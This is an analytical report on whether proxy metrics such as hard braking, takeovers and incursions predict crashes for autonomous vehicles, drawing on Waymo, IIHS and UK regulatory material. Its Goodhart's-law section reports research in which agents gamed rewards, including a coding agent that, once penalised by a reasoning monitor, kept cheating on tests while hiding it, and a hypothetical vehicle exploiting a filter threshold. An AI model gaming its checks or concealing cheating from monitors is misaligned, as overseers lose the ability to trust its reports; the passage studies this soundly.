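| Crash rate where hard braking is twice as common | 17% higher | 1.4% higher |
| Crash rate where it is 70 times as common | 2.7 times as high | 9% higher |

Both coefficients are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments even a tiny association can be. In California, segments with a ramp had about 3.5 times the crash rate of similar segments without one, so ramps are far more informative than hard braking. Li and colleagues illustrate their result with a short stretch of freeway between two ramps in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and hard braking there was over 70 times as common as on the average Californian freeway. Their coefficient for California associates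 that much extra braking with only 9% more crashes.

The true association may be stronger than these figures, because the braking data cover only September 2025 and noise in a predictor usually pulls its coefficient towards zero. Li and colleagues call hard braking a reliable and substantially correlated proxy, which fits the Virginia result better than the California one. They attribute the difference between the states to traffic, infrastructure and driving habits. Whatever the reason, nobody could use the Virginia coefficient to estimate crashes in California.

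The study does not test whether braking predicts crashes, because nearly all the crashes happened before the braking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the finding therefore applies only to factors that change slowly, such as road layout.

It also compares places rather than drivers, which is a larger obstacle to judging an agent. Poor visibility at a junction causes both hard braking and crashes among everyone who uses it. The drivers who brake hard there don't necessarily crash more than the others, and they may crash less because they brake in time. If a developer tunes an agent to brake more gently, the junction remains as dangerous as before.

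People and software also crash for different reasons. Li and colleagues cite two conditions from earlier work for using near-crashes in place of crashes: both kinds of event should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Their own study examines the correlation but not the causes.

### Disengagements and crashes in California

The evidence on disengagements comes from reports that companies filed with the California DMV. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an early study that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. The study also found that accidents correlated strongly with miles driven, but any fleet with a constant crash risk would show that correlation. The ratio of 178 to 1 isn't much use either, because Apple's change in how it defined a disengagement altered its disengagement rate by a factor of about 1,800.

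*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched crash reports with disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 and found 41 crashes that involved a disengagement. In 19 of them the operator had taken over as a precaution, and in 16 the operator was reacting to a reckless road user nearby. None of the disengagements resulted from a fault in the vehicle's perception, hardware or software. Operators mostly took over in response to a danger that had already appeared, so the takeovers could hardly have served as a warning of it. Some of the takeovers were also missing from the companies' disengagement reports.

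In *Exploratory investigation of disengagements and crashes in autonomous vehicles under mixed traffic*, Khattak, Fontaine and Smith used one model for three outcomes: a disengagement with a crash, a disengagement without a crash, and a crash without a disengagement. Software failures and the behaviour of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. They conclude that disengagements help keep these cars safe, which is reasonable for test cars with supervisors.

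However, the three outcomes leave out the driving in which neither event occurred. Invented numbers in the same ratio of 178 to 1 show why this matters. Each entry is in miles.

| | Crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 10 | 1,770 |
| No disengagement | 10 | ? |

If the missing number is 1,770, a crash is equally likely in a mile with or without a disengagement. If it is a million, a crash is about 560 times as likely in a mile with a disengagement as in a mile without one. The three known numbers are consistent with both cases. Even the complete table would show only that disengagements and crashes tend to happen in the same places, as expected if the same hazard causes both. Testing whether disengagements predict crashes requires disengagement data from one period and crash data from a later one.

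Sinha, Vu and colleagues (2021), in *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle*, examined trends in the reports of Google and its successor Waymo. Software-initiated disengagements almost stopped as the miles accumulated, while driver-initiated ones continued at a slightly rising rate. The software may have improved, or drivers may have learned to anticipate its failures and take over first, which would have reduced software-initiated disengagements without much improvement in the technology. Sinha and colleagues think the explanation is somewhere between the two, but it can't be determined from the reports.

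They also examined 259 crash reports. Another party was at fault in 88% of the crashes, and 62% were rear-end collisions. A takeover usually means the supervisor doubted what the car was about to do, so there is little reason to expect takeovers to predict how often other drivers rear-end it. A fair test would need crashes the car could have caused or avoided, but the supervisors prevent many of those.

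Comparing companies doesn't establish that disengagements are a good proxy for crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that each company chooses its own routes. If a company with many disengagements also had many crashes, its routes might explain both.

### How Waymo counts crashes against human drivers

Validation therefore needs crashes from cars that drive without a supervisor, together with their mileage. Waymo has by far the largest public record of this kind. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

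| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |

These figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury, 80 with an airbag and 183 with any injury. The human benchmark takes several steps to construct:

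1. Waymo's researchers take police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate, and keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road in the comparison. This leaves out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and the human mileage includes all of them, so a rate of crashes per mile would make people look almost twice as safe as a fleet that counts every crash one of its cars is in.
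3. They weight each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.
4. For crashes with any injury, they add an allowance for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

The weighting in step 3 can be written as

benchmark = Σ wᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the human crash rate in area i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice elsewhere. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the benchmark is 5. Human drivers who do only a quarter of theirs downtown average 3.

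Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the benchmark for any injury would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such allowance for the other two outcomes, although people probably fail to report some of those crashes too. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents how people actually drive rather than how well a careful person could.

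The figure for serious injuries rests on only three crashes, which are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number from 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark of about 58 is exact, the true reduction lies between 85% and 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. One more confirmed case would hardly affect the comparison with people, changing the reduction from 95% to 93%, but it would raise Waymo's own rate by a third, which matters when testing whether that rate has changed.

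### An outside check on the record

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, made its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded those that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand.

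They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. The judgement is subjective, but a partial check supports it. The reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes rated reportable and 16% of those rated not reportable.

In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that might have been reported, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

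The San Francisco result depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers throughout the urban area, which includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city. They put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and the choice of streets presumably explains most of the rest. The official mileage is also uncertain. It fell by 18% in Phoenix in 2024 and rose by 29% in San Francisco, and Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the states reported it.

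Waymo's injury figures are lower partly because there were fewer people to hurt, as the Waymo vehicle had no occupants in 31 of the 64 crashes. This cannot explain the 68% reduction in crashes of all kinds. Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people does not make a fleet safe. Still, two methods with different weaknesses lead to the same conclusion, that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The comparisons share one input, because the IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's published mileage.

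The IIHS could not do the same for any other company because, at the time of the study, the others published little or no driverless mileage. Cruise, for example, had 41 driverless crashes that might have been reported to the police, but nobody outside the company can turn them into a rate without its mileage. Teoh and colleagues ask for mileage by month and location, separated into driverless and supervised operation. Researchers would also need it by software version to validate a proxy.

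### Takeovers from one fleet, crashes from another

Nobody appears to have published proxy metrics and crash data for the same fleet in a form that would allow a test of whether the proxies predict or cause crashes. Waymo comes closest, but its published takeovers come from test cars with supervisors and its crash record comes from cars without supervisors. The two groups differ in routes and probably in software, since companies use test cars to try out changes. Supervised testing has also been shrinking. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), reports that test mileage in California fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, probably because Waymo moved more of its driving from testing to commercial service. California did not require companies to report the commercial miles to the DMV.

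Waymo's study of 2019 added together actual and simulated contacts from one fleet but did not test whether one predicted the other. Researchers who used extreme value theory to estimate crash risk from near misses had no crash records precise enough to check their estimates.

A usable dataset would have one row for each software version and city, with the mileage, the count of each proxy and the number of crashes by severity. It would have to be large. If a company divided 271 million miles equally among 20 versions, each would have about nine injury crashes, and chance alone would typically move that count by three, or 33%. If the versions' true crash rates differed by about 15%, even a perfect proxy would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the counted crashes. With 20 versions, a correlation must exceed 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the correlation for a perfect proxy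 would usually not be significant.

A company could test the causal claim more directly by giving an update to a random half of its cars and comparing the proxy and the crashes between the two halves. As in a drug trial, random assignment removes differences in weather, traffic and routes. Waymo reports that it drives millions of miles a week. If it drives five million, it would need about five months for an 80% chance of confirming that an update had halved injury crashes. For the same chance of confirming a 20% reduction, it would need more than three years, and it would have replaced both versions long before then.

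### Spotting a change after an update

A more modest goal is to find out quickly whether an update has made something worse. Suppose past experience leads a developer to expect 10 takeovers in a certain amount of driving, and after the update there are 16. If takeovers occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of exactly k of them is

P(k) = e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / k!

The chances for 16 and more add up to 4.9%, so a developer who raises an alarm at 16 would be wrong about one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If the update has doubled the takeover rate, the count will reach 16 in 84% of cases.

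The expected count reaches 10 sooner for more common events. The table assumes that Waymo's driverless fleet drives five million miles a week and that its Californian test cars drive 64,000 miles a week, their average last year.

| Event | Miles until 10 are expected | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 904 million | 3.5 years |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 34 million | 7 weeks |
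| Crash with any injury | 15 million | 3 weeks |
| Reported takeover in a test car | 0.19 million | 3 weeks |

Injury crashes in the large fleet accumulate as fast as reported takeovers in the small one. A company of Waymo's size therefore has less reason to use takeovers to monitor common kinds of harm after release than a company with Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars. Takeovers are still useful before release, when the alternative is to discover faults only after they harm passengers or pedestrians.

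Suppose an update doubled the rate of serious-injury crashes and the fleet then drove another 271 million miles, which would take about a year. The company would expect six such crashes, up from three in the earlier miles. But even if the rate had not changed, at least six of the nine crashes would happen after the update about one time in four, so the doubling would not be apparent even after a year.

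Frequent updates make detection harder. A version that lasts a week would have about three injury crashes, and an alarm with a false-alarm rate of about 5% would detect a doubling only half the time. A developer who checks a takeover count every week with the same false-alarm rate will get two or three false alarms a year. Raising the threshold from 16 to 22 takeovers would almost eliminate them, but the alarm would then detect only 36% of doublings.

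The 4.9% also assumes that takeovers are independent, but a single construction site on a busy route can cause several in a day. If the variance of the counts is twice what the formula assumes, the chance of 16 or more takeovers when the underlying rate has not changed rises to about 11%. The developer can estimate the actual variance from weeks in which the software stayed the same. Even a real rise in takeovers may happen only because supervisors are watching a new version more closely.

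### How much of the old record still counts

Waymo's figures combine all its software releases. The company argues that dividing the miles by release would reduce the statistical power of the comparison, that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that safety researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' emergency braking systems. These are good reasons to use the pooled rate for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but that rate is less informative about the latest release. Waymo assesses the safety of new releases separately. It evaluates each candidate against a set of criteria before release and uses the crash record afterwards to check that this process works.

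If many releases passed the same process and the fleet that ran them had few crashes, it is reasonable to argue that the next release to pass will probably be safe too. This argument is convincing for a release that resembles the earlier ones, but less so for one with new sensors or a redesigned neural network, because there is not yet evidence that the process catches the faults such a change can introduce.

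One way to put a number on the carry-over is to count each old mile, and each old crash, as a fraction δ of a new one:

estimated rate = (δ × old crashes + new crashes) / (δ × old miles + new miles)

Suppose a new version has 12 injury crashes in its first 10 million miles. The old rate of 183 in 271.3 million miles implies about 7 for that distance.

| Weight on the old record (δ) | Estimated injury crashes per million miles |
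|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

With full weight on the old record, the estimate barely moves from 0.67, although a count of 12 or more would occur only about 4% of the time if the new version were as safe as the old. With no weight on the old record, the estimate reflects the new crashes immediately but is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 2.1. The developer can detect a conflict with the old record from the new version's crashes, but by the time there are enough crashes to determine the right weight, the old record is hardly needed. The developer therefore has to choose the weight δ using engineering knowledge of what the update changed, preferably before the crashes come in.

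Some parts of a crash record carry over to an updated car better than others. About 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were collisions in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. In the smaller IIHS sample, the Waymo car was in front in 13 of 15 such crashes between two vehicles. How often the car is hit from behind depends largely on other drivers, so an update may not change it much. Only 15 of the injury crashes were collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the car's own decisions matter more. If an update doubled those, the total would rise by 8%. A developer should therefore compare versions separately for each type of crash, even though the counts are smaller.

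The link between a proxy and harm may also change with an update. If an old version had one injury crash for every 1,000 near misses, a developer might use that ratio to forecast the new version's crashes. The forecast can be wrong. In Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, for example, the errors that remained after training were more likely to get past the emergency-braking monitor. The developer can trust the old ratio more if the same kind of update has preserved it several times before.

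Evidence that a proxy failed in one setting also may not apply to another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the result of the arrhythmia trial too far. The trial enrolled a high-risk group of heart-attack survivors, but doctors came to avoid flecainide in patients with other heart conditions, for whom there were no direct data. Similarly, fewer takeovers might accompany more crashes in one fleet because its supervisors had stopped paying attention, but this need not happen in a fleet whose developer regularly checks what its supervisors miss.

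## Where good numbers mislead

A proxy validated against past harm can still mislead the people who use it. A developer may use it to select software or train the agent, or may take a good record on one kind of road as evidence about another. A regulator may assume that a fleet with few minor accidents will have few disasters.

### When the count becomes the target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to collapse when a government uses them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, to a degree that depends on how strongly they optimize for it.

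Selecting among finished versions is a gentle push. Suppose a developer measures the same proxy for many candidates and picks one with a good score p. If the relationship between proxy and safety is roughly a straight line, then

average safety of candidates with that score = ρ × p

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and true safety, and both quantities count standard deviations from the average candidate. With a correlation of 0.3, a version that scores two standard deviations better on the proxy will on average be only 0.6 standard deviations safer. If both quantities follow a bell curve, there is also a 26% chance that it is less safe than the average candidate.

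Picking that version is still better than picking at random, but it would be a mistake to report the improvement in the proxy as an improvement in safety. Driving the chosen version for longer removes the part of the gap that came from luck in the count, but not the part that exists because the proxy measures something other than safety. The straight line may also fail at the extremes, where an extremely low takeover count may be due to a logging fault or an indifferent supervisor.

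Training optimises a metric much more strongly than selection does, because it can produce behaviour that no version showed when the developer measured the correlation. For example, suppose a small delivery vehicle has a safety filter that intervenes whenever a person is within 5 m, and each intervention reduces the agent's reward. At first the vehicle passes people at a distance of 4 m while moving at 2 m/s, so the filter intervenes every time. The vehicle can brake at 5 m/s², so it could stop within 0.4 m.

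After training, the vehicle keeps 5.1 m away from everyone. At that distance it never triggers the filter, so the correction count falls from one per pedestrian to zero, and the vehicle can earn more reward by travelling at 10 m/s. It now needs 10 m to stop. If a child runs into its path 5.1 m ahead, the vehicle will hit the child at 7 m/s, about 16 miles per hour, even if it brakes instantly.

A filter that triggers on stopping distance would prevent this trick, but every rule has a boundary that an agent could exploit. A developer can also compare how closely the agent passes people before and after training. If 2% of passes were between 5 and 5.5 m before training and 40% are afterwards, the agent has probably learned the threshold.

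Experiments have produced the same pattern. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control automated cars in simulated traffic where a ramp joined a highway. They wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller neural networks merged as intended, but a larger one learned to hold a car back on the ramp, which kept the highway clear and fast while the traffic behind that car waited. Average speed rose, but journeys took longer. The proxy worked for weaker agents and failed for a stronger one, so validating a proxy once may not be enough if training continues.

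In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a language-model agent on programming tasks, and it found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. A second model read the agent's written reasoning and flagged the cheating, which the agent often described openly. The researchers then penalised the agent for reasoning that the monitor flagged. The flags became rare, which would have looked like a great improvement, but the agent had learned to go on cheating without mentioning it. The researchers recommend leaving such reasoning largely free from training pressure so that it remains useful for monitoring.

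Penalising corrections doesn't always end this way. Tests with the filter switched off showed that Yang and colleagues' agents had learned to avoid obstacles under such a penalty.

Another remedy is to limit how far training may take the agent from familiar behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that a proxy's correlation with the true goal holds in the situations an existing policy reaches, but training can lead the agent to situations where the correlation disappears. Developers commonly limit how much the agent's choice of action may change in a given situation, but small changes in action can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues instead limit how much the situations the agent reaches may change. In simulations that included traffic control and insulin dosing, this generally led to better performance on the true goal. However,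 it also prevents the agent from discovering improvements far from its old behaviour.

A measure kept out of training, like the separate detector for rule violations, stays informative only while nobody uses it to choose between versions. A developer who trains 30 versions and releases the first one that does well on the measure has made it a target too, although a weaker one than a measure used in training.

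### Waymo on the freeway

A proxy can mislead even if nobody optimises it. The agent may move to conditions in which its good record is weak evidence of safety, as happened when Waymo's driverless cars began to use freeways.

Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area*. The company knew that freeways would bring different dangers. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, pointed to more severe collisions at higher speeds and to differences in construction and police activity. The problems that followed involved construction and police activity.

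These are the construction-zone incursions that Waymo or the California DMV has dated:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Incursions | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Passed ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 5 November | US Route 101, near Burlingame | 3 | Entered an active closure |

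The first 13 come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo was required to file. After the April incursions, a Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its handling of closures, and it restricted freeway driving again after the May incursions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* includes a passenger's account of what an incursion could look like. Elliot Slade said that the car carrying him and his partner in May sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance.

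On 8 June Waymo decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The recall was a software update that improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance and better information about planned closures. According to the filing, the company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July.

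The day after the incident with the three cars near Burlingame, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because, it said, they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited recurring incursions into active construction zones and noted that the latest ones had followed corrective action. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. A company spokesperson told Kelety (2026) of the Associated Press that the construction-zone encounters in November involved no injuries or collisions.

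The four months without an incursion after the recall were weak evidence that the update had worked. In the roughly 188 days from the launch to the May restrictions, the dated incursions fell on three days, or about one every 63 days. If such days occur at random and their rate hadn't changed, the chance of at least 133 days without one is e^(−133/63), or about 12%. This figure is rough because the filing mentions "other events" that it doesn't describe, and the amount of freeway driving changed over the year.

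Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", yet 15 of the 16 incursions happened on days with several. Human drivers make different mistakes at a confusing closure, but every car with the same software that reaches it may make the same one. If they do, formulas that treat each event as independent will overstate how much a period without incidents proves.

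#### Which proxies would have noticed?

Most of the measures described so far would have missed a smooth drive through a closed lane.

| Measure | Would it register an incursion? |
|---|---|
| Crashes | No, if the car hits nothing |
| Takeovers | No, because nobody is at the wheel |
| Immobilizations | Only if the car stops and a person has to drive it away |
| Hard braking | Only if the car brakes hard enough |
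| Time to collision | Only if a worker, vehicle or machine is close enough ahead |
| Rule violations in the car's own log | Only if the software recognises the closure |
| Rule violations from police reports or closure schedules | Yes, if somebody reports the car or matches its route with the schedule |

The recall report gives two possible causes for the May incursions. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. The log would show ordinary driving in the first case but might contain a violation in the second, because the car had detected the closure and driven in anyway. Comparing trip logs with the road authority's list of closures could have caught the Phoenix incursions whether or not the cars had understood the signs, because the work there was planned.

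Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it could not have included the incursions. Its low crash rates may be accurate, but they don't measure how these cars behave around freeway construction.

#### Two readings of the order

One reading is that California acted on a valid warning. Construction workers stand on the road, and a car travelling at 65 miles per hour needs about 60 m to stop even if it brakes at 7 m/s². Waiting for an injury before acting would defeat the purpose of a proxy. The absence of injuries also doesn't show that incursions are fairly harmless. The recall report mentions no collision in the 13 earlier cases. If all 16 incursions ended without injury, the chance of an injury per incursion could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. If cars that enter the same closure face much the same danger, there were only four independent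 trials, and the upper limit rises to 53%.

The other reading gives more weight to Waymo's overall safety record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts that record with the order barring Waymo from freeways. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that by the newspaper's own analysis Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew. People also drive into work zones, and nobody has published a human rate of incursions that would show whether Waymo's cars do so more often. A ban could conceivably increase harm, since it may put some passengers in human-driven cars or send the robotaxis along city streets with more junctions and pedestrians.

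The case for the order seems stronger. The missing human benchmark is a gap, but the recurrence matters whatever that benchmark would show. Waymo had identified the fault, written a remedy, installed it in every affected car and judged it good enough to resume. If the new incursions had the same cause, that judgement was wrong. Trust in each new version rests partly on the company's release process, which had apparently passed a fix that didn't fully work. The order is also narrow. It doesn't stop the surface-street service, where the good record does apply, and it ends when Waymo demonstrates effective corrections.

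A permit can be this narrow from the start. SFCTA proposed five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service, with limits on fleet size, hours, area, speed, type of road and weather. A company would advance by meeting performance standards over a set mileage, and the regulator could send it back a stage. The proposal separates risk management, which limits how much danger the public faces while evidence is scarce, from proof of safety, which needs far more data. California's order is risk management, so arguing that Waymo's cars are safer than people on average does not address it.

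Stages don't help much if the metrics miss the new danger. SFCTA's main metrics are collisions, obstruction of emergency responders, unplanned stops, disengagements and vehicle retrievals. The encounter with the Highway Patrol might count as an obstruction, but none of these metrics would record a car that drives smoothly through an empty closed lane. Each new set of operating conditions needs its own list of possible failures, with a metric for each, before the cars arrive.

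### Do small accidents predict large ones?

Safety engineers have debated since the 1930s whether minor events warn of severe ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety programmes were based on the inference that preventing accidents at the bottom would prevent a proportionate number at the top.

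Critics dispute both the ratio and the inference drawn from it. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, argued in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check the ratio, because the records behind it no longer exist, and that severe injuries often have causes of their own. The standard example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people after a tower overfilled with flammable liquid, a hazard that preventing slips and cut hands does not reduce. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had wrongly taken its improving personal injury rates as evidence that it was controlling the hazards of its refining processes.

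The evidence for the triangle is stronger than this example suggests. Yorio and Moore (2018) examined records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later, presumably because badly run sites have more of every kind of accident. A count of minor injuries can therefore help an inspector decide which mine to visit, even though reducing those injuries may not reduce the risk of a roof collapse.

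Waymo's figures allow a small test of whether the ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes is constant. In the company's human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 causes a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones. There were three, and if the ratio held, chance would produce so few only about 1% of the time. Without the benchmark's allowance for unreported injury crashes, the prediction would be about 15. Using the human ratio would therefore have made Waymo look more dangerous than it was. On a freeway, where collisions are faster, the same method could easily underestimate the danger.

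The ratio also varies with the type of crash. The table shows crashes with any injury and crashes in which an airbag deployed. The two groups overlap, but an airbag can deploy without anyone being hurt.

| Type of crash | Waymo: injury | Waymo: airbag | Human benchmark: injury | Human benchmark: airbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 88 | 34 | 169 | 57 |
| Vehicles collide at an intersection | 15 | 12 | 404 | 241 |
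| Vehicles collide side to side | 12 | 3 | 68 | 23 |

For every ten injury crashes at intersections, Waymo had eight with an airbag deployment, compared with about four for every ten rear-end injury crashes. If an update halved the rear-end injury crashes and changed nothing else, total injury crashes would fall by 24%, but the fleet would be just as likely to have a violent collision at an intersection.

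The bottom of the triangle is even less representative. In 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle crashes Waymo reports, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. A fleet could eliminate all these car-park bumps without changing how it reacts to a row of cones.

Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind, and the idea works better with that restriction. Developers can apply it by tracking separate precursors for each severe outcome. For a collision with a road worker, the relevant minor events are incursions into closed lanes, late recognition of cones and high speed near people in the road. Contacts while parking should be counted as precursors to a different outcome. Developers can also grade minor events by how badly they could have ended, so that driving past a road crew at 60 miles per hour without incident counts for more than denting a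 bumper.

### Several measures, each tied to a claim

The usual response to these problems is to use several measures, since a failure that doesn't show up in one may show up in another. Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) recommend this in *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for Britain's Department for Transport. They define a safety performance indicator as a measure collected over time, cleaned of false alarms, sorted by operating conditions and divided by exposure. For example, they count a single collision as a measure and collisions per million miles as an indicator.

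Their starting list has three lagging indicators: collisions by severity, injuries to passengers, and other hazards that have occurred, such as fires. The leading indicators they think companies could record right away are closeness to other road users, disengagements, speed and acceleration, and breaches of traffic rules. For some of these, they suggest measuring both how often an event happens and its share of driving time. This would distinguish a car that clips the edge of a closed lane for two seconds from one that drives along it for two minutes.

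UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, links each indicator to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The case makes claims, and an indicator comes with a threshold at which the evidence contradicts one of them. Suppose a company claims that its cars enter no more than one in 10,000 of the closed freeway lanes they approach. The indicator is

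incursion rate = closed lanes entered ÷ closed lanes approached

By the rule of 3, supporting the claim at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 approaches without an incursion. Evidence against it could come much sooner. If the claim were true, the chance of a car entering any of the first 100 closures would be only about 1%. Five incursions in a day, as in Phoenix, would be normal only if the fleet had approached about 50,000 closures that day. Perren and colleagues make the same point about collision rates, which can show that a vehicle is less safe than its target long before they could show that it meets the target.

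Tying indicators to claims in advance also settles what to do when the indicators disagree. A good crash rate cannot make up for a failed claim about construction zones, as it could in a single average score, because the two support different parts of the argument.

#### The British plans

Britain is developing a similar approach to monitoring. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must assess the performance of the self-driving fleet every year. The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) proposes that vehicles should drive at least as safely as "careful and competent" human drivers. It also describes a draft United Nations regulation that would require manufacturers to submit a safety case and keep monitoring their vehicles in service. The government expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

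The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* envisages an in-use regulator that would draw on reports from police and highway authorities as well as companies, and possibly on cameras and complaints from the public. The regulator could fine a company, order it to fix a fault, or change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information would be a crime. An infraction is anything the vehicle does in automated mode that would be an offence or attract a penalty charge if a human were driving. The government asks in the document how a company might determine that its vehicle has committed an infraction, so it had not yet solved the problem of detecting them.

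Companies and other respondents disagree about the leading indicators. In the Department for Transport's summary of 80 responses, published alongside the consultation, many respondents ask for data on near misses, and some want reporting to be compulsory. Several companies say near misses are neither useful nor practical for judging an automated system, and would rather check whether the claims in the safety case hold true in service. The companies have a point about unvalidated counts, and Perren and colleagues concede that nobody has established how leading indicators correlate with harm in automated vehicles. The two proposals are compatible, however, because checking in service that a car keeps a safe distance from cyclists, for example, requires recording when it comes too close.

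Perren and colleagues suggest a way to justify each indicator as data arrive. If 10% of the events that trigger an indicator are collisions, 60% are clear risks and 30% are false alarms, they conclude that it is seven times as useful for statistics as collisions alone, because it captures seven times as many relevant events. This is too generous, because nobody has shown that reducing the events reviewers judged risky would reduce collisions. The calculation also leaves out collisions that happen without triggering the indicator, which should worry a regulator most.

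Choosing who sets the thresholds involves a similar compromise. A manufacturer can fit them closely to its own vehicle and routes, but then nobody can compare companies, and the manufacturer has a reason to be lenient. A regulator's uniform thresholds allow comparison but may suit no vehicle well. Perren and colleagues suggest starting with manufacturers' thresholds and moving to uniform ones as evidence accumulates.

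#### Measures that fail together

Combining measures helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose four proxies each correlate with safety at 0.3. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the four correlates with safety at about 0.53, so a version that scores two standard deviations better on the average is about 1.1 standard deviations safer, compared with 0.6 for the same improvement on a single proxy. If the proxies overlap heavily, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two, the average correlates with safety at only about 0.33, so it is hardly more informative than one proxy alone.

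Combining measures catches fewer dangerous events than their separate miss rates suggest if the measures share a weakness. Suppose that three measures each miss 20% of dangerous events. If they miss events independently, all three miss the same event only 0.8% of the time. But if all three depend on the car's perception software, and that software fails to recognise 15% of dangerous events, the combination misses at least 15%. Adding more measures that depend on the same software does not lower that minimum.

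Time to collision, logged violations and the car's own estimate of risk all depend on what the car has recognised, so a car that doesn't recognise a freeway construction zone can score well on all of them. Adding a closure schedule from the road authority would improve this set of metrics more than adding ten more measurements from the vehicle. Such a schedule would still miss unannounced traffic breaks, like the one on Interstate 280 that became widely known because somebody filmed it.
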